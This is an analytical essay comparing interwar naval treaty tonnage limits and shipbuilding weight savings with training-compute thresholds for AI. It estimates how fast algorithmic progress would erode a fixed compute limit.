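The two British ships are not a true pair, because the 1930 treaty stopped Britain from building more 8-inch cruisers. The Royal Navy improved the protection of the Kent class, but the ships ended up at about 10,900 tons, more than a thousand tons heavier than when new.

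Machinery is easier to compare than whole ships because pounds per shaft horsepower do not depend on how a navy divided the rest of the weight. By Kingcome's figures, destroyer machinery became only 0.6 per cent lighter each year, less than half the rate for cruisers, because it was already very light at the end of the First World War.

Fuel economy also improved. The Royal Navy's *Recent Developments in the Design of Machinery for Destroyers* gives the V and W classes a range of 4,100 miles on 370 tons of oil, and the G class of the mid-1930s 5,950 miles on 455 tons. Distance per ton of fuel therefore rose by 18 per cent, or about 1 per cent a year. According to the paper, these ranges are suitable for comparing the ships but not accurate for conditions at sea. A captain would have valued the extra range, but little of the improvement would show up in treaty tonnage.

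### Excess tonnage, changed priorities and better weapons

Comparing ships by declared tonnage often overstates what engineers achieved, because some ships were heavier than their navies declared. Sims and colleagues put three classes of nominally 10,000-ton cruisers at 11,680 tons (Italy's Fiume), 10,940 tons (Japan's Myoko) and 11,350 tons (Japan's Takao). The Takao's excess of 1,350 tons equals all the savings that the American engineer thought possible in 1929, and the Fiume's excess was larger. Germany's Admiral Hipper class, also officially 10,000 tons, displaced about 14,000. The three Deutschlands were 6 to 23 per cent over their limit by the usual figures.

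Japan's Mogami class shows how much an inaccurate tonnage could change a comparison. Japan announced a cruiser of 8,500 tons with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, or 1.76 guns per thousand tons. The Brooklyn class had fifteen 6-inch guns on a nominal 10,000 tons, or 1.50 per thousand, so the Japanese ships appeared to be 18 per cent better. After the Japanese Navy had repaired and widened the unstable ships, they displaced about 11,200 tons and had only 1.34 guns per thousand tons, 11 per cent below the Brooklyn's figure. The apparent lead of 18 per cent was equal to more than a decade of engineering progress at 1.5 per cent a year.

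Navies also changed what they wanted from a cruiser. France gave the Duquesne 120,000 horsepower and a speed of nearly 34 knots, but hardly any armour beyond thin plates around the magazines. The next French class, the Suffren, had a hull of the same dimensions but less power and more protection, an exchange France could have made in 1922. A British cruiser plant weighed 46 pounds per shaft horsepower, and at that rate giving up 10,000 horsepower saved about 205 tons.

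Britain made a similar choice when it followed the Kent and the closely related London class with smaller heavy cruisers, including the Exeter. The designers removed one of the four turrets, which allowed a 3-inch belt on a displacement of only 8,390 tons. The Exeter therefore had much more armour per ton than the Kent but fewer guns per ton, and neither difference is much evidence about British shipbuilding methods.

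Other improvements raised fighting power while adding little weight. While the Pensacola and its sister were under construction, the Navy realised that it could fit them with directors, which aim all of a ship's main guns from one position high above the deck and weighed very little compared with a turret. The guns would then be effective at much longer ranges than the designers had expected.

Guns, ammunition and armour improved too. In the Wichita, the crew could load and fire each gun in a turret separately, which helped keep the shells of a salvo closer together. The Brooklyn class had a new rapid-firing 6-inch gun that the fleet liked. Designers also had to allow for a new, longer 6-inch shell that could pierce more armour than they had assumed.

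The Wichita's belt was made of a better type of armour than the belts of earlier American cruisers. According to the article on the ship, an 8-inch gun could pierce it at 10,000 yards, compared with 16,400 yards for the older type. Some of that difference may come from thickness, but improving the quality of armour adds no weight.

Equivalent tonnage leaves out nearly all of these gains, so total fighting power per ton must have risen faster than 1 to 2 per cent a year. How much faster is uncertain, because the value of a director or a better shell depended on the enemy, the weather and the crew's training. Excellent fire control, for example, would have helped a cruiser little in a close-range fight in the dark.

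### How scholars use tonnage now

Political scientists still add up tonnage to compare navies. The most comprehensive dataset, Crisher and Souva's *Power at Sea* (2014), covers 1865 to 2011 and gives the total tonnage of each country's main warships in each year, along with that country's share of the world total. In a summary of the project, Crisher and Souva explain that an ideal measure would account for every ship's weapons, speed, armour, manoeuvrability and communications. They decided that no analyst could reduce so many differences to a single number, so they used displacement instead, citing the Washington treaty as a precedent.

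They considered counting guns instead, but rejected this because a 12-inch gun is not equal to an 8-inch one, and because submarines, aircraft carriers and missiles made guns less important. They also acknowledge that a navy's total tonnage may indicate its overall strength, but does not show how well it would fight or whether its ships are better than those of another navy with the same tonnage.

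Crisher and Souva's dataset reflects technical change mainly through its rules on which ships to include. They divide history into four periods, each starting when a new type of warship becomes dominant, and set different rules for each. From 1880 to 1905, a ship needed at least 2,000 tons and a main gun of 5 inches or more. From 1906 to 1946, the rules also include all submarines and aircraft carriers, as well as smaller surface ships with at least 1,000 tons and three torpedo tubes.

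The data count all tons within a period equally, so a ton in 1937 counts the same as a ton in 1922. If engineering alone raised fighting power per ton by 1 to 2 per cent a year, a ton in 1937 would have provided 16 to 35 per cent more fighting power. This is a serious problem for comparisons of the British fleets of 1922 and 1937.

The rise in fighting power per ton matters much less for comparing two countries in the same year, because each country's share of the total is wrong only to the extent that one navy is ahead of the others. At 1.5 per cent a year, a navy with a five-year lead in building methods would get about 8 per cent more fighting power from each ton. That is less than the excess weight of the Takao class, so in the 1930s false declarations could distort a comparison between navies more than a moderate lead in engineering could.

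Other researchers combine tonnage with other measures. To study whether naval power encouraged trade in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the economist Rahman (2015) also used the number of sailors and where each navy had sent its ships. Crisher and Souva's update, *Power at sea 2.0* (2026), extends their data to 2025 and adds 20 variables, so that researchers can compare several measures of naval power. In *naval data project*, Crisher recommends the new version because it also corrects errors in the first.

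Naval Gazing's *Measuring Fleets* (2025) is more sceptical of any single total and favours comparing navies type by type, with carriers set against carriers and submarines against submarines. Different totals can rank the same navies differently. The Soviet Union overtook Britain as the second-largest naval power in 1949 by the combined number of submarines and warships of frigate size or larger. It did so somewhat later by tonnage, because it had many submarines but few large ships.

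The same article warns that all the tonnages in a comparison must use the same definition, which is difficult because sources use different ones. The Pensacola's standard displacement was 9,100 tons, but the Navy Department lists 10,617 tons for the ship on trial. ibiblio's *CA-24 USS Pensacola* gives 9,100 as the "normal" displacement, a term the Navy used for a ship carrying two-thirds of its fuel and stores, and 11,512 tons at full load. Comparing one ship's standard displacement with another's full load could therefore introduce an error of 27 per cent, as large as the whole gain from the savings of 1929 with a multiplier of 2.

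## How did governments respond as tonnage told them less?

The treaty powers added limits on guns, on numbers of ships and on whole types of ship, and in 1936 they stopped limiting each fleet's total tonnage. No government adjusted its tonnage limits to account for better shipbuilding. Better engineering was only a small reason for the changes. Governments worried mainly about cost and about what their rivals were building, and the limits on total tonnage lapsed because Japan demanded a navy as large as those of Britain and the United States.

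### Did the limits cause the savings?

If the treaties pushed navies to build lighter, any limit on weight tends to undermine itself by encouraging methods that make tonnage a poorer measure. If navies would have adopted those methods anyway, tonnage would have become a poorer measure at much the same rate without a treaty.

Engineers of the time gave the treaties some of the credit for weight saving. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Welding Versus Riveting New Construction* (1937) calls the premium on saving weight "a powerful influence" on the spread of welding. Warship machinery had always been lighter for its power than merchant machinery, and the Royal Navy's *Machinery Weights in Modern Warships* credits the Washington treaty only with intensifying the demand for lighter machinery. The clearest case of a limit leading directly to lighter ships is the bonus the US Navy paid the builders of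 its first treaty cruisers.

But the same methods were spreading where no treaty applied. A U.S. Naval Institute article of October 1928 noted that builders were already welding the ironwork of bridges and buildings instead of riveting it, and using aluminium in large airships. Adam and colleagues describe welding in 36 deep-sea trawlers, most of them about 160 feet long. These ships fished Arctic waters up to 2,000 miles from port and had to bring the catch home before it spoiled, so their owners had their own reasons to want a lighter hull. Welding also had advantages unrelated to weight. According to a report in Maritime History of the Great Lakes, the American welding engineer James Owens liked welded foundations for a ship's auxiliary machinery because designers did not have to complete the plans for that machinery before the main contracts.

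The Royal Navy is the best evidence that the treaty limits did not make navies adopt every available method of saving weight. It had the same 10,000-ton limit on cruisers as the US Navy, and the treaty pushed it towards high-tensile steel and aluminium, but it hardly welded at all in the 1920s.

The incentive to save weight also came mostly from the limits on individual ships. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation*, points out that Britain and the United States stayed well below their total tonnage for cruisers and smaller ships until the end of the treaty period. While they had thousands of tons to spare, they did not need lighter cruisers in order to build more of them.

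The treaties slowed progress in one respect, because navies ordered fewer ships. The 1928 article warned that without new ships, judgements about new methods would "rest only on theory". In Britain, orders for guns and armour shrank so far that the combined firm of Vickers-Armstrong became the only supplier. Hall calls technical change in ships and guns between the wars "extremely slow" compared with the twenty years before 1914 or after 1945. He excludes aircraft, radar and anti-submarine methods, where he thinks the important advances took place.

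Other historians credit the treaties with a good deal of innovation. The best-known case comes from the military historian John Kuehn, who discusses his book on the US Navy's General Board in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Agents of Innovation* (2009). Pearlman (2010), in a review of the book also titled *Agents of Innovation*, thinks Kuehn proves that the Washington treaty made the US Navy stronger by 1941 even though it froze battleship construction. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that draws on Kuehn, Roger Dingman, a historian of the Washington conference, credits the combination of treaty and budget limits with producing new designs for battleships, carriers and submarines.

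Much of that innovation, however, was a response to a different clause. The Washington treaty stopped the United States from fortifying its islands in the western Pacific, so its fleet would have to fight far from a base. In 1925 the Chief of Naval Operations, Edward Eberle, proposed to compensate with modernised battleships, longer-range submarines and more carrier aircraft, none of which required a lighter hull. Dingman also thinks the treaty made British admirals more conservative and led the Japanese Navy to focus too narrowly on ratios and a single decisive battle. If one treaty had such different effects on three navies, the limits alone cannot explain the innovation. The limits probably brought existing methods into American cruisers a few years early.

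### The German offer and Dunkerque

Germany's first Panzerschiff strained the tonnage limits before it was launched. When the Allies learned what the ship would be like, Germany offered to stop building it if the Washington powers would admit Germany to their system with 125,000 tons of capital ships. Britain and the United States were willing to make concessions, but France refused any change to the Treaty of Versailles.

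The French had good reason to refuse. Versailles allowed Germany six armoured ships of 10,000 tons, or 60,000 tons in all, so the offer would have more than doubled its allowance. It would also have let Germany build ships of up to 35,000 tons. Germany's total would have been 24 per cent of Britain's but 71 per cent of France's. The offer also suggests that the German navy valued tonnage more than engineering, since it was ready to give up its most ingenious design for a larger allowance.

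France then spent almost three years deciding how to respond. In February 1930 the prime minister, André Tardieu, said that a new type of battleship obliged France to build 70,000 tons of capital ships before 1936, and reporters for Papers Past thought he meant the German one. In June 1931 the Chamber of Deputies suspended work on a planned 23,000-ton battleship. According to Papers Past's *French Navy*, the Socialist Joseph Paul-Boncour objected that France need not fear the Deutschland and that Italy could use the French ship as an excuse to build its own.

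At about the same time, according to Boal's *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of Western European Affairs*, the French government expected to offer to abandon the ship if Germany stopped building the Deutschland type. In October 1932, however, the French Cabinet decided to proceed with the ship, now named Dunkerque, because Germany was building a third pocket battleship of that type, according to Papers Past's *Disarmament Delay*.

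France had thus answered a ship of nominally 10,000 tons with one more than twice as large. It was responding to the German ships' guns, speed, range and number, and their declared tonnage hardly mattered. Paul-Boncour's warning proved right. Time later reported that Italy was building two ships of 35,000 tons and that France was planning two more. By March 1936 Germany had two ships of 26,000 tons under construction, the Admiralty's spokesman told Parliament (Hansard, 1936).

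### Britain's case for smaller ships

Throughout the period, Britain wanted lower limits on ship size, mainly to save money. It could not afford the 70 cruisers it wanted at 10,000 tons each. Weapons and Warfare gives this as the reason Britain tried to lower the cruiser limits at the 1927 Geneva conference and again at London in 1930. The Auckland Star's *Hybrid Cruisers* (1931) repeats a London report that the Royal Navy would build no more ships of the Washington type, which it called a hybrid "born of political expediency".

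Britain proposed limiting capital ships to 25,000 tons, but the United States insisted on 35,000. Britain gave way once other European navies were building or planning ships of that size. According to a telegram published by the U.S. State Department, France still pressed for 28,000 tons and 12-inch guns during the 1936 negotiations and mentioned governments with heavy financial obligations.

A lower limit would also have offset better engineering, though nobody seems to have proposed it for that reason. If equivalent tonnage rose by 1.5 per cent a year, a ship built in 1937 to match a 35,000-ton ship of 1922 would have needed

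35,000 / 1.015^15 ≈ 28,000 tons

This is exactly what France asked for, but only by coincidence. The rate comes from cruisers, and the French were trying to save money.

The 1936 treaty came close to providing for such a correction. In the official UK Foreign Office text, Article 28 required Britain to begin consultations in late 1940 about a new conference. The governments were to discuss whether "experience gained in the interval in the design and construction of capital ships" might allow smaller ships or guns, but most of them were at war by then.

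### Limits on guns and types

President Hoover made the most ambitious attempt to replace tonnage. In 1929 he devised an algebraic formula that was supposed to compare exactly the fighting strength of different navies' ships. His representative at the League of Nations disarmament talks in Geneva was ready to explain it in confidence to any government that asked. According to Time, the commission adjourned without debating the formula, and neither Britain nor Japan had asked to see it.

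Governments found it easier to limit other features beside tonnage. Besides setting separate totals for cruisers with larger and smaller guns, the 1930 treaty limited the number with guns above 6.1 inches, as the text held by the National Library of New Zealand shows:

| | Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | Total tonnage | Average per ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 180,000 | 10,000 |
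| British Commonwealth | 15 | 146,800 | 9,787 |
| Japan | 12 | 108,400 | 9,033 |

If the treaty had limited only total tonnage, the United States could have built twenty cruisers within its allowance by learning to fit the same guns into 9,000 tons. Because the treaty also limited the number of cruisers, a navy could use better engineering only to improve each ship, not to build more of them.

The 1936 treaty banned ships of certain sizes. Until 1943 its members could not lay down cruisers above 8,000 tons or most capital ships below 17,500 tons, although an escape clause allowed larger cruisers if another power built them. New capital ships also needed main guns of at least 10 inches. A ship like the Deutschland, with 11-inch guns on 10,000 tons, counted as a capital ship and fell between the two tonnage limits. The treaty therefore in effect banned new pocket battleships, and the negotiators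 did not have to decide how much tonnage their fighting power was equivalent to.

A gap this wide was also hard to close by engineering. An 8,000-ton cruiser would have needed more than fifty years of improvement at 1.5 per cent a year to reach an equivalent tonnage of 17,500.

The same treaty required governments to exchange much more information. At least four months before laying a keel, a government had to declare the ship's length, beam and draught, its horsepower and speed, its type of machinery and fuel, its guns and torpedo tubes, and roughly how many aircraft it would carry. A foreign naval staff could use the dimensions to check the declared displacement. If L, B and T are length, beam and draught in feet, and c is the share of that box that the underwater hull fills, then

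displacement = L × B × T × c / 35

because 35 cubic feet of sea water weigh one long ton. The Deutschland was 596 feet long at the waterline and 67.9 feet wide, and drew 19 feet at standard displacement. If its hull filled 50 to 55 per cent of the box, which is a reasonable range for a fast warship, it displaced about 11,000 to 12,100 tons. To displace only 10,000, it would have had to fill about 45 per cent.

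This check depends on honest figures. A government that understated the draught by one foot would have lowered the result by 5 per cent.

### Comparing fleets and capping them

The treaties limited tonnage in two ways, and better engineering affects each very differently. Article IV of the Washington treaty, in the text at ibiblio, gave each power a total for capital ships, which fixed the relative size of the fleets. Article V limited every capital ship to 35,000 tons, whoever built it.

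Suppose that navies A and B have tonnages T_A and T_B, and that each ton provides fighting power q_A and q_B. Then

power of A / power of B = (q_A × T_A) / (q_B × T_B)

If both navies adopt the same methods, q_A and q_B rise together and cancel out, so the ratio of tonnage is still a good guide to relative strength. But a tonnage limit meant to cap a ship's fighting power becomes less effective, because the power of the largest permitted ship is q × T, which rises as fast as q does when T is fixed.

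*Special Characteristics Ersatz Preussen* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1929), written by an engineer, gives the best reason to expect the ratios to survive. Nothing prevented the American, British or French navies from welding as extensively as the Germans. The engineer believed that American technique was already as good and that the main obstacle was "a certain excess of conservatism". The new methods were also in commercial use, so no navy could keep them to itself for long.

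Navies adopted weight-saving methods at different speeds. In June 1929 Owens was dismayed that Germany was far ahead of the United States in welding naval ships, according to a report in the Great Lakes Art Database. Such leads gave a modest advantage. The Washington treaty gave Japan 60 per cent of the American capital-ship tonnage. At a gain of 1.5 per cent a year, a five-year lead in building methods would have raised Japan's effective strength to about 65 per cent. Japan would have needed a ten-year lead to reach the 70 per cent that its admirals wanted.

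Five percentage points still mattered to diplomats. In 1930 Japan's naval leaders bitterly opposed a settlement that gave them 69.75 per cent overall in the smaller types of warship, but little more than 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. Countries could also lose an engineering lead, as Japan did in welding large hulls after the typhoon of 1935.

The age of the ships also mattered, since a new ship used newer methods than an old one of the same tonnage. Hall reports that Britain and the United States thought it wise to leave some of their tonnage unused so that they could build more combat-effective ships later. Waiting five years would have been worth about 8 per cent in equivalent tonnage. Saving money was at least as important a reason, and both governments also hoped that the next conference would lower the limits. Japan, by contrast, was at or near its limit in each of the smaller types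 of warship in 1930.

### Germany under a different limit

Germany was an exception to the argument about ratios. Other navies could copy the welding used in its Deutschland, but under the Washington treaty a ship with 11-inch guns would have counted against their limited capital-ship tonnage. Britain and the United States already had enough heavier ships not to need one, but France's permitted total was only a third as large as theirs.

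The Versailles limit was meant to keep each German ship weak, but it failed. Engineering was only partly responsible, since the second and third ships exceeded the limit by more than the weight welding saved. The treaty also set no maximum gun calibre, so designers could sacrifice speed to carry 11-inch guns. An 8-inch limit would have ruled out the pocket battleship no matter how well German yards could weld.

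The definition of tonnage may have mattered as much as welding did. The Otago Daily Times' *Poison-Gas Battleship* (1929) claims that the Allies had intended the 10,000 tons to include some fuel, and that the German constructors chose to leave all of it out. If so, the designers freed up weight for other uses without any new technology.

In June 1935 Britain replaced the Versailles limits with a ratio that let Germany build up to 35 per cent of the tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies, or 45 per cent in submarines. According to the U.S. State Department, the ratio applied in principle to each type of ship separately. Germany also promised to keep to the ratio whatever other powers built (NavWeaps, *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs*). The British government defended the agreement in Parliament by saying that Germany was already building a fleet outside the Versailles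 limits (Hansard, 1935).

A ratio was much less vulnerable to better engineering. Even with a five-year engineering lead, Germany's 35 per cent would have been worth less than 38 per cent. Hall argues that the agreement may have helped Britain in the coming war, although it did nothing to restrain German building. Because the British knew how large a German fleet to expect, they did not spend money they needed for aircraft on extra battleships.

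### Why the treaties ended

The limits on total tonnage ended because governments could not agree on how to divide it. Japan demanded a "common upper limit" for all the major navies, and in December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the existing treaties. In July 1935, a month after its agreement with Germany, Britain announced that it would abandon ratios as the basis for a general treaty. Papers Past says this decision disappointed the Americans.

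Davis (1936), the head of the American delegation, told a Senate committee in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* that every power at the London conference except Britain and the United States had refused to continue the existing limits and ratios. He did not mention better ships as a reason, either in that testimony or in his reply to the Japanese proposal at the conference. In *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, he argued that equal navies would not make countries equally secure, because some had longer coasts to defend or more distant possessions. Both sides still considered each country's share of tonnage worth arguing about.

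Historians mostly give political explanations too. Dingman describes how opponents of the treaties took control of the Japanese Navy after 1930, and how governments came to see warship orders as a way to revive their economies. Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, emphasise American isolationism during the Depression, which persuaded Japanese leaders that the United States would not use its greater wealth to outbuild them.

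The treaties were also weak because they left some ships out. Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) argues that the Washington limits on battleships only moved the competition to heavy cruisers and submarines. Hall likewise concludes that the system was vulnerable because it was neither geographically nor technically comprehensive. A navy could exploit such gaps with the shipbuilding methods of 1922.

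Hall is harsher about the mid-1930s agreements, which he thinks did not change what their signatories built. To bring in the Soviet Union, for example, Britain accepted seven Soviet cruisers with 7.1-inch guns, because Soviet arsenals could not easily change to the permitted calibre.

Engineering did contribute through the Deutschland, which alarmed France and helped start a new round of battleship building in Europe. But that ship owed more to its designers' choices and its excess weight than to welding. If Japan had not withdrawn, regular conferences could probably have dealt with the gradual improvement in shipbuilding. If that improvement was 1.5 per cent a year, lowering the battleship limit from 35,000 to about 32,500 tons would have offset five years of it.

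Governments raised the limit to 45,000 tons in 1938, after Japan had refused to say what it was building, according to the U.S. State Department's *Naval clauses*. Hall puts the ships of Japan's new Yamato class at 66,000 tons. The higher limit alone let each battleship grow by 29 per cent, as much as about 17 years of better engineering would have added at the same rate.

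## How fast does algorithmic progress weaken training compute as a measure of AI capability?

Better algorithms cut the training compute needed for a given level of AI performance by a factor of roughly two to six each year. Lighter hulls and machinery raised fighting power per treaty ton by only 1 to 2 per cent a year. A fixed compute limit would therefore go out of date much faster than the naval limits did. But the gap in capability is smaller than these rates suggest, because capability rises slowly as compute grows.

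### What the count measures

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, and a program adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. With the usual design, this takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token:

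training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens of text takes about 10^24 operations. A thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would finish in about a month.

Training compute appeals to regulators for much the same reasons that displacement appealed to the delegates at Washington. It is a single number that a developer can calculate before training starts, as a naval constructor calculated displacement from drawings. It also predicts capability fairly well among models that a company has trained in the same way. But it measures only what goes into a model, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation.

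Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by holding performance fixed. If an old method needs C operations to reach some level and a new method needs C′, then

efficiency gain = C / C′

Equivalent tonnage holds a ship's features fixed in the same way. The term "algorithmic progress" covers more than algorithms in the narrow sense. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also includes better data and training techniques.

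### Estimates from past models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known early estimate for language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They compared hundreds of models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the total gain from that work as 22,000-fold. Over eleven full years, that is closer to 2.5-fold a year, so the annual rate depends somewhat on how one counts the years.

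A bigger problem is that newer models had both better algorithms and more compute, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill (2025) that correcting for this might reduce the estimate about tenfold. That would leave a 2,200-fold gain, or about twofold a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two causes. They first needed a measure of capability that covered many years, because most benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) soon become too easy. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, assuming that each score depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

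score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply scores rise. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale, the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 on its high setting has a capability of 2.65.

The next step was to relate capability to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

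In this formula, k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated k only from models that shared a training method and differed in size, so that better algorithms could not distort it. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

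e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This estimate is very uncertain because k rests on only twelve models. Using Llama 2 alone gives about fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

They also got a higher central estimate, ninefold a year, by tracking the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models. The two groups differ because a company can build one of the most capable models by using more compute with ordinary methods.

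### Why the size of the training run matters

The formula assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with and without various improvements. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain over a typical older model, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate results. Shipbuilders had a similar problem with welding and high-tensile steel.

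Even with published estimates for methods the researchers did not test, the total gain at this small scale was less than 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold. Most of the difference seems to come from two changes that help more in larger runs.

The more important change was the Transformer, a design from 2017 that most language models now use. It replaced an older design called the LSTM. In the experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. At the compute budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the trend implies a gain of 352-fold. Developers also learned to train large models on more text for their size, which was worth another 3.7-fold. All the other improvements together added 2.6-fold:

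352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

This is about 2.1-fold a year. The two big changes account for 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

The 352-fold figure is a fairly bold extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, so a small error in the slope of the trend would make a large difference at the scale of 2023. Still, it plausibly explains why large historical gains are so hard to reproduce in small experiments. It also suggests that progress is uneven, so a regulator who relied on the average rate might see little change for several years and then a very large one.

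Past rates of algorithmic progress may overstate how fast algorithms would improve under a compute limit. Developers achieved those rates while compute budgets were growing about fourfold a year, and some of the gain came from moving to larger runs, where the Transformer had a larger advantage. A limit that stopped the growth in compute would also stop that part of the gain.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. For a series of ever larger Transformers with one further improvement, Gundlach and colleagues find gains of about 63 per cent a year relative to the LSTM, but none relative to ordinary Transformers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the choice of baseline causes little distortion if AI companies measure their progress every few months, as he guesses they do.

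Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, came closer to testing what happens under a fixed limit. They trained small models using the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10^19 operations, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so they can reasonably be multiplied, which gives about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

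A budget of 10^19 operations is tiny, and Patel and Han give reasons why results might differ for larger models. Careful selection of text helps a small model more, because it has less capacity to spare. Researchers have also done much of their work on model design to keep very large training runs from breaking down, and small runs do not show that benefit.

Other engineering work keeps ever faster chips fully used. As *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains, an outside observer would see this as growth in compute, not algorithmic progress. This work would not help a developer get more out of a fixed number of operations.

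### Has progress sped up?

Recent progress has probably been faster than these past rates. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its combined index of benchmarks has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began at about the time developers started to rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards success. They used it to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

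Some of the strongest evidence that algorithms now matter more than compute comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capability. Kaplan also reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were among the most capable anywhere. Public estimates of the compute used had typically been too high. If studies of algorithmic efficiency used such estimates, they credited compute with some gains that came from better algorithms.

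According to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10^26.

OpenAI has published its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. More compute also lowers the loss, so algorithms did not necessarily improve seven times as fast. Progress on measures of capability did not speed up nearly as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

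Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that an independent analysis found a smaller acceleration, with Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the pace of algorithmic progress alone doubled, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, because two years' progress would happen in one.

### Five years under a fixed limit

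Suppose that a government limits every training run to 10^24 operations and leaves the limit alone. If efficiency improves by a factor r each year, then after t years a run at the limit can match what once took

10^24 × r^t operations

| Basis of the rate | Gain per year | Time for the compute needed to halve | Gain in five years | Original compute that a run of 10^24 would match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
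| Patel and Han, small runs | 1.9-fold | 13 months | 24-fold | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 11 months | 41-fold | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Round figure close to the 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 8 months | 243-fold | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6-fold | 5 months | 7,776-fold | 7.8 × 10^27 |

Fighting power per treaty ton rose by 1 to 2 per cent a year, or 5 to 10 per cent in five years. If navies had achieved all the weight savings that the American engineer thought possible in 1929, the gain would have been 8 to 15 per cent. At 1.5 per cent a year, fighting power per ton would have taken 47 years to double, and the total gain from 1922 to 1937 would have been about 25 per cent. AI developers would achieve the same gain in about two and a half months if their algorithms became three times as efficient each year.

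A compute limit would also be much harder to adjust than the treaties' battleship limit. Lowering the battleship limit by about 7 per cent would have offset five years of better shipbuilding. To offset five years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year, a regulator would have to lower the compute limit from 10^24 operations to about 4 × 10^21.

The lowest rate in the table may be the most realistic for a strict limit, because Patel and Han measured it at a fixed, though very small, budget. Even at that rate, the gain over five years is 24-fold, and the uncertainty about AI would undermine the basic comparison only if progress almost stopped.

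### How far can the savings go?

Every ship needs a hull and engines, which limits how much weight designers can save. Even if both had weighed nothing, a 10,000-ton cruiser could have carried only 2.2 to 2.5 times as much of everything else, and real ships could never come close to this. Algorithmic progress of threefold a year gives AI developers a 2.5-fold gain in ten months.

Training compute must also have a floor, since a model cannot learn from text without processing it, but that floor is unknown, and past progress gives little indication of where it lies. Developers may run short of improvements well before they reach it. Patel and Han point out that companies can improve a fixed collection of text only so much. They did not test whether AI-generated text could make up for a shortage.

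### What is a 243-fold gain worth?

Two fleets of identical ships differ in strength roughly as their tonnage does, at least if one counts guns. AI capability, by contrast, rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, multiplying compute by 243 adds

0.168 × ln 243 ≈ 0.9

which is a little less than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Multiplying it by 7,776 adds about 1.5. The most capable models have been improving by about 0.55 a year, or 2.75 in five years, with the help of growing compute. A fixed limit would therefore still slow progress considerably, even though developers could get far more out of each operation.

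The logarithm makes the gain look small partly because of the scale. Ho and colleagues also compared their capability scores with the length of the tasks that models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. They found that task length grows exponentially with the score:

task length ∝ e^(3.69C)

A rise of 0.9 then means tasks nearly 30 times as long. Together, the two formulas imply that task length grows roughly as the 0.6 power of compute, so multiplying compute by ten makes the tasks about four times as long. The researchers call this reading of the scores fairly speculative. It still shows that a regulator who cares about long, independent tasks has more reason to worry about better algorithms than one who looks only at the capability score.

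### Gains that the training count misses

Navies could improve a ship's fire control or shells without adding much weight. AI developers can likewise make a model more capable with little or no extra training compute. For example, a reasoning model can use more compute to answer each question, which doesn't count as training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though the models cost much more to run.

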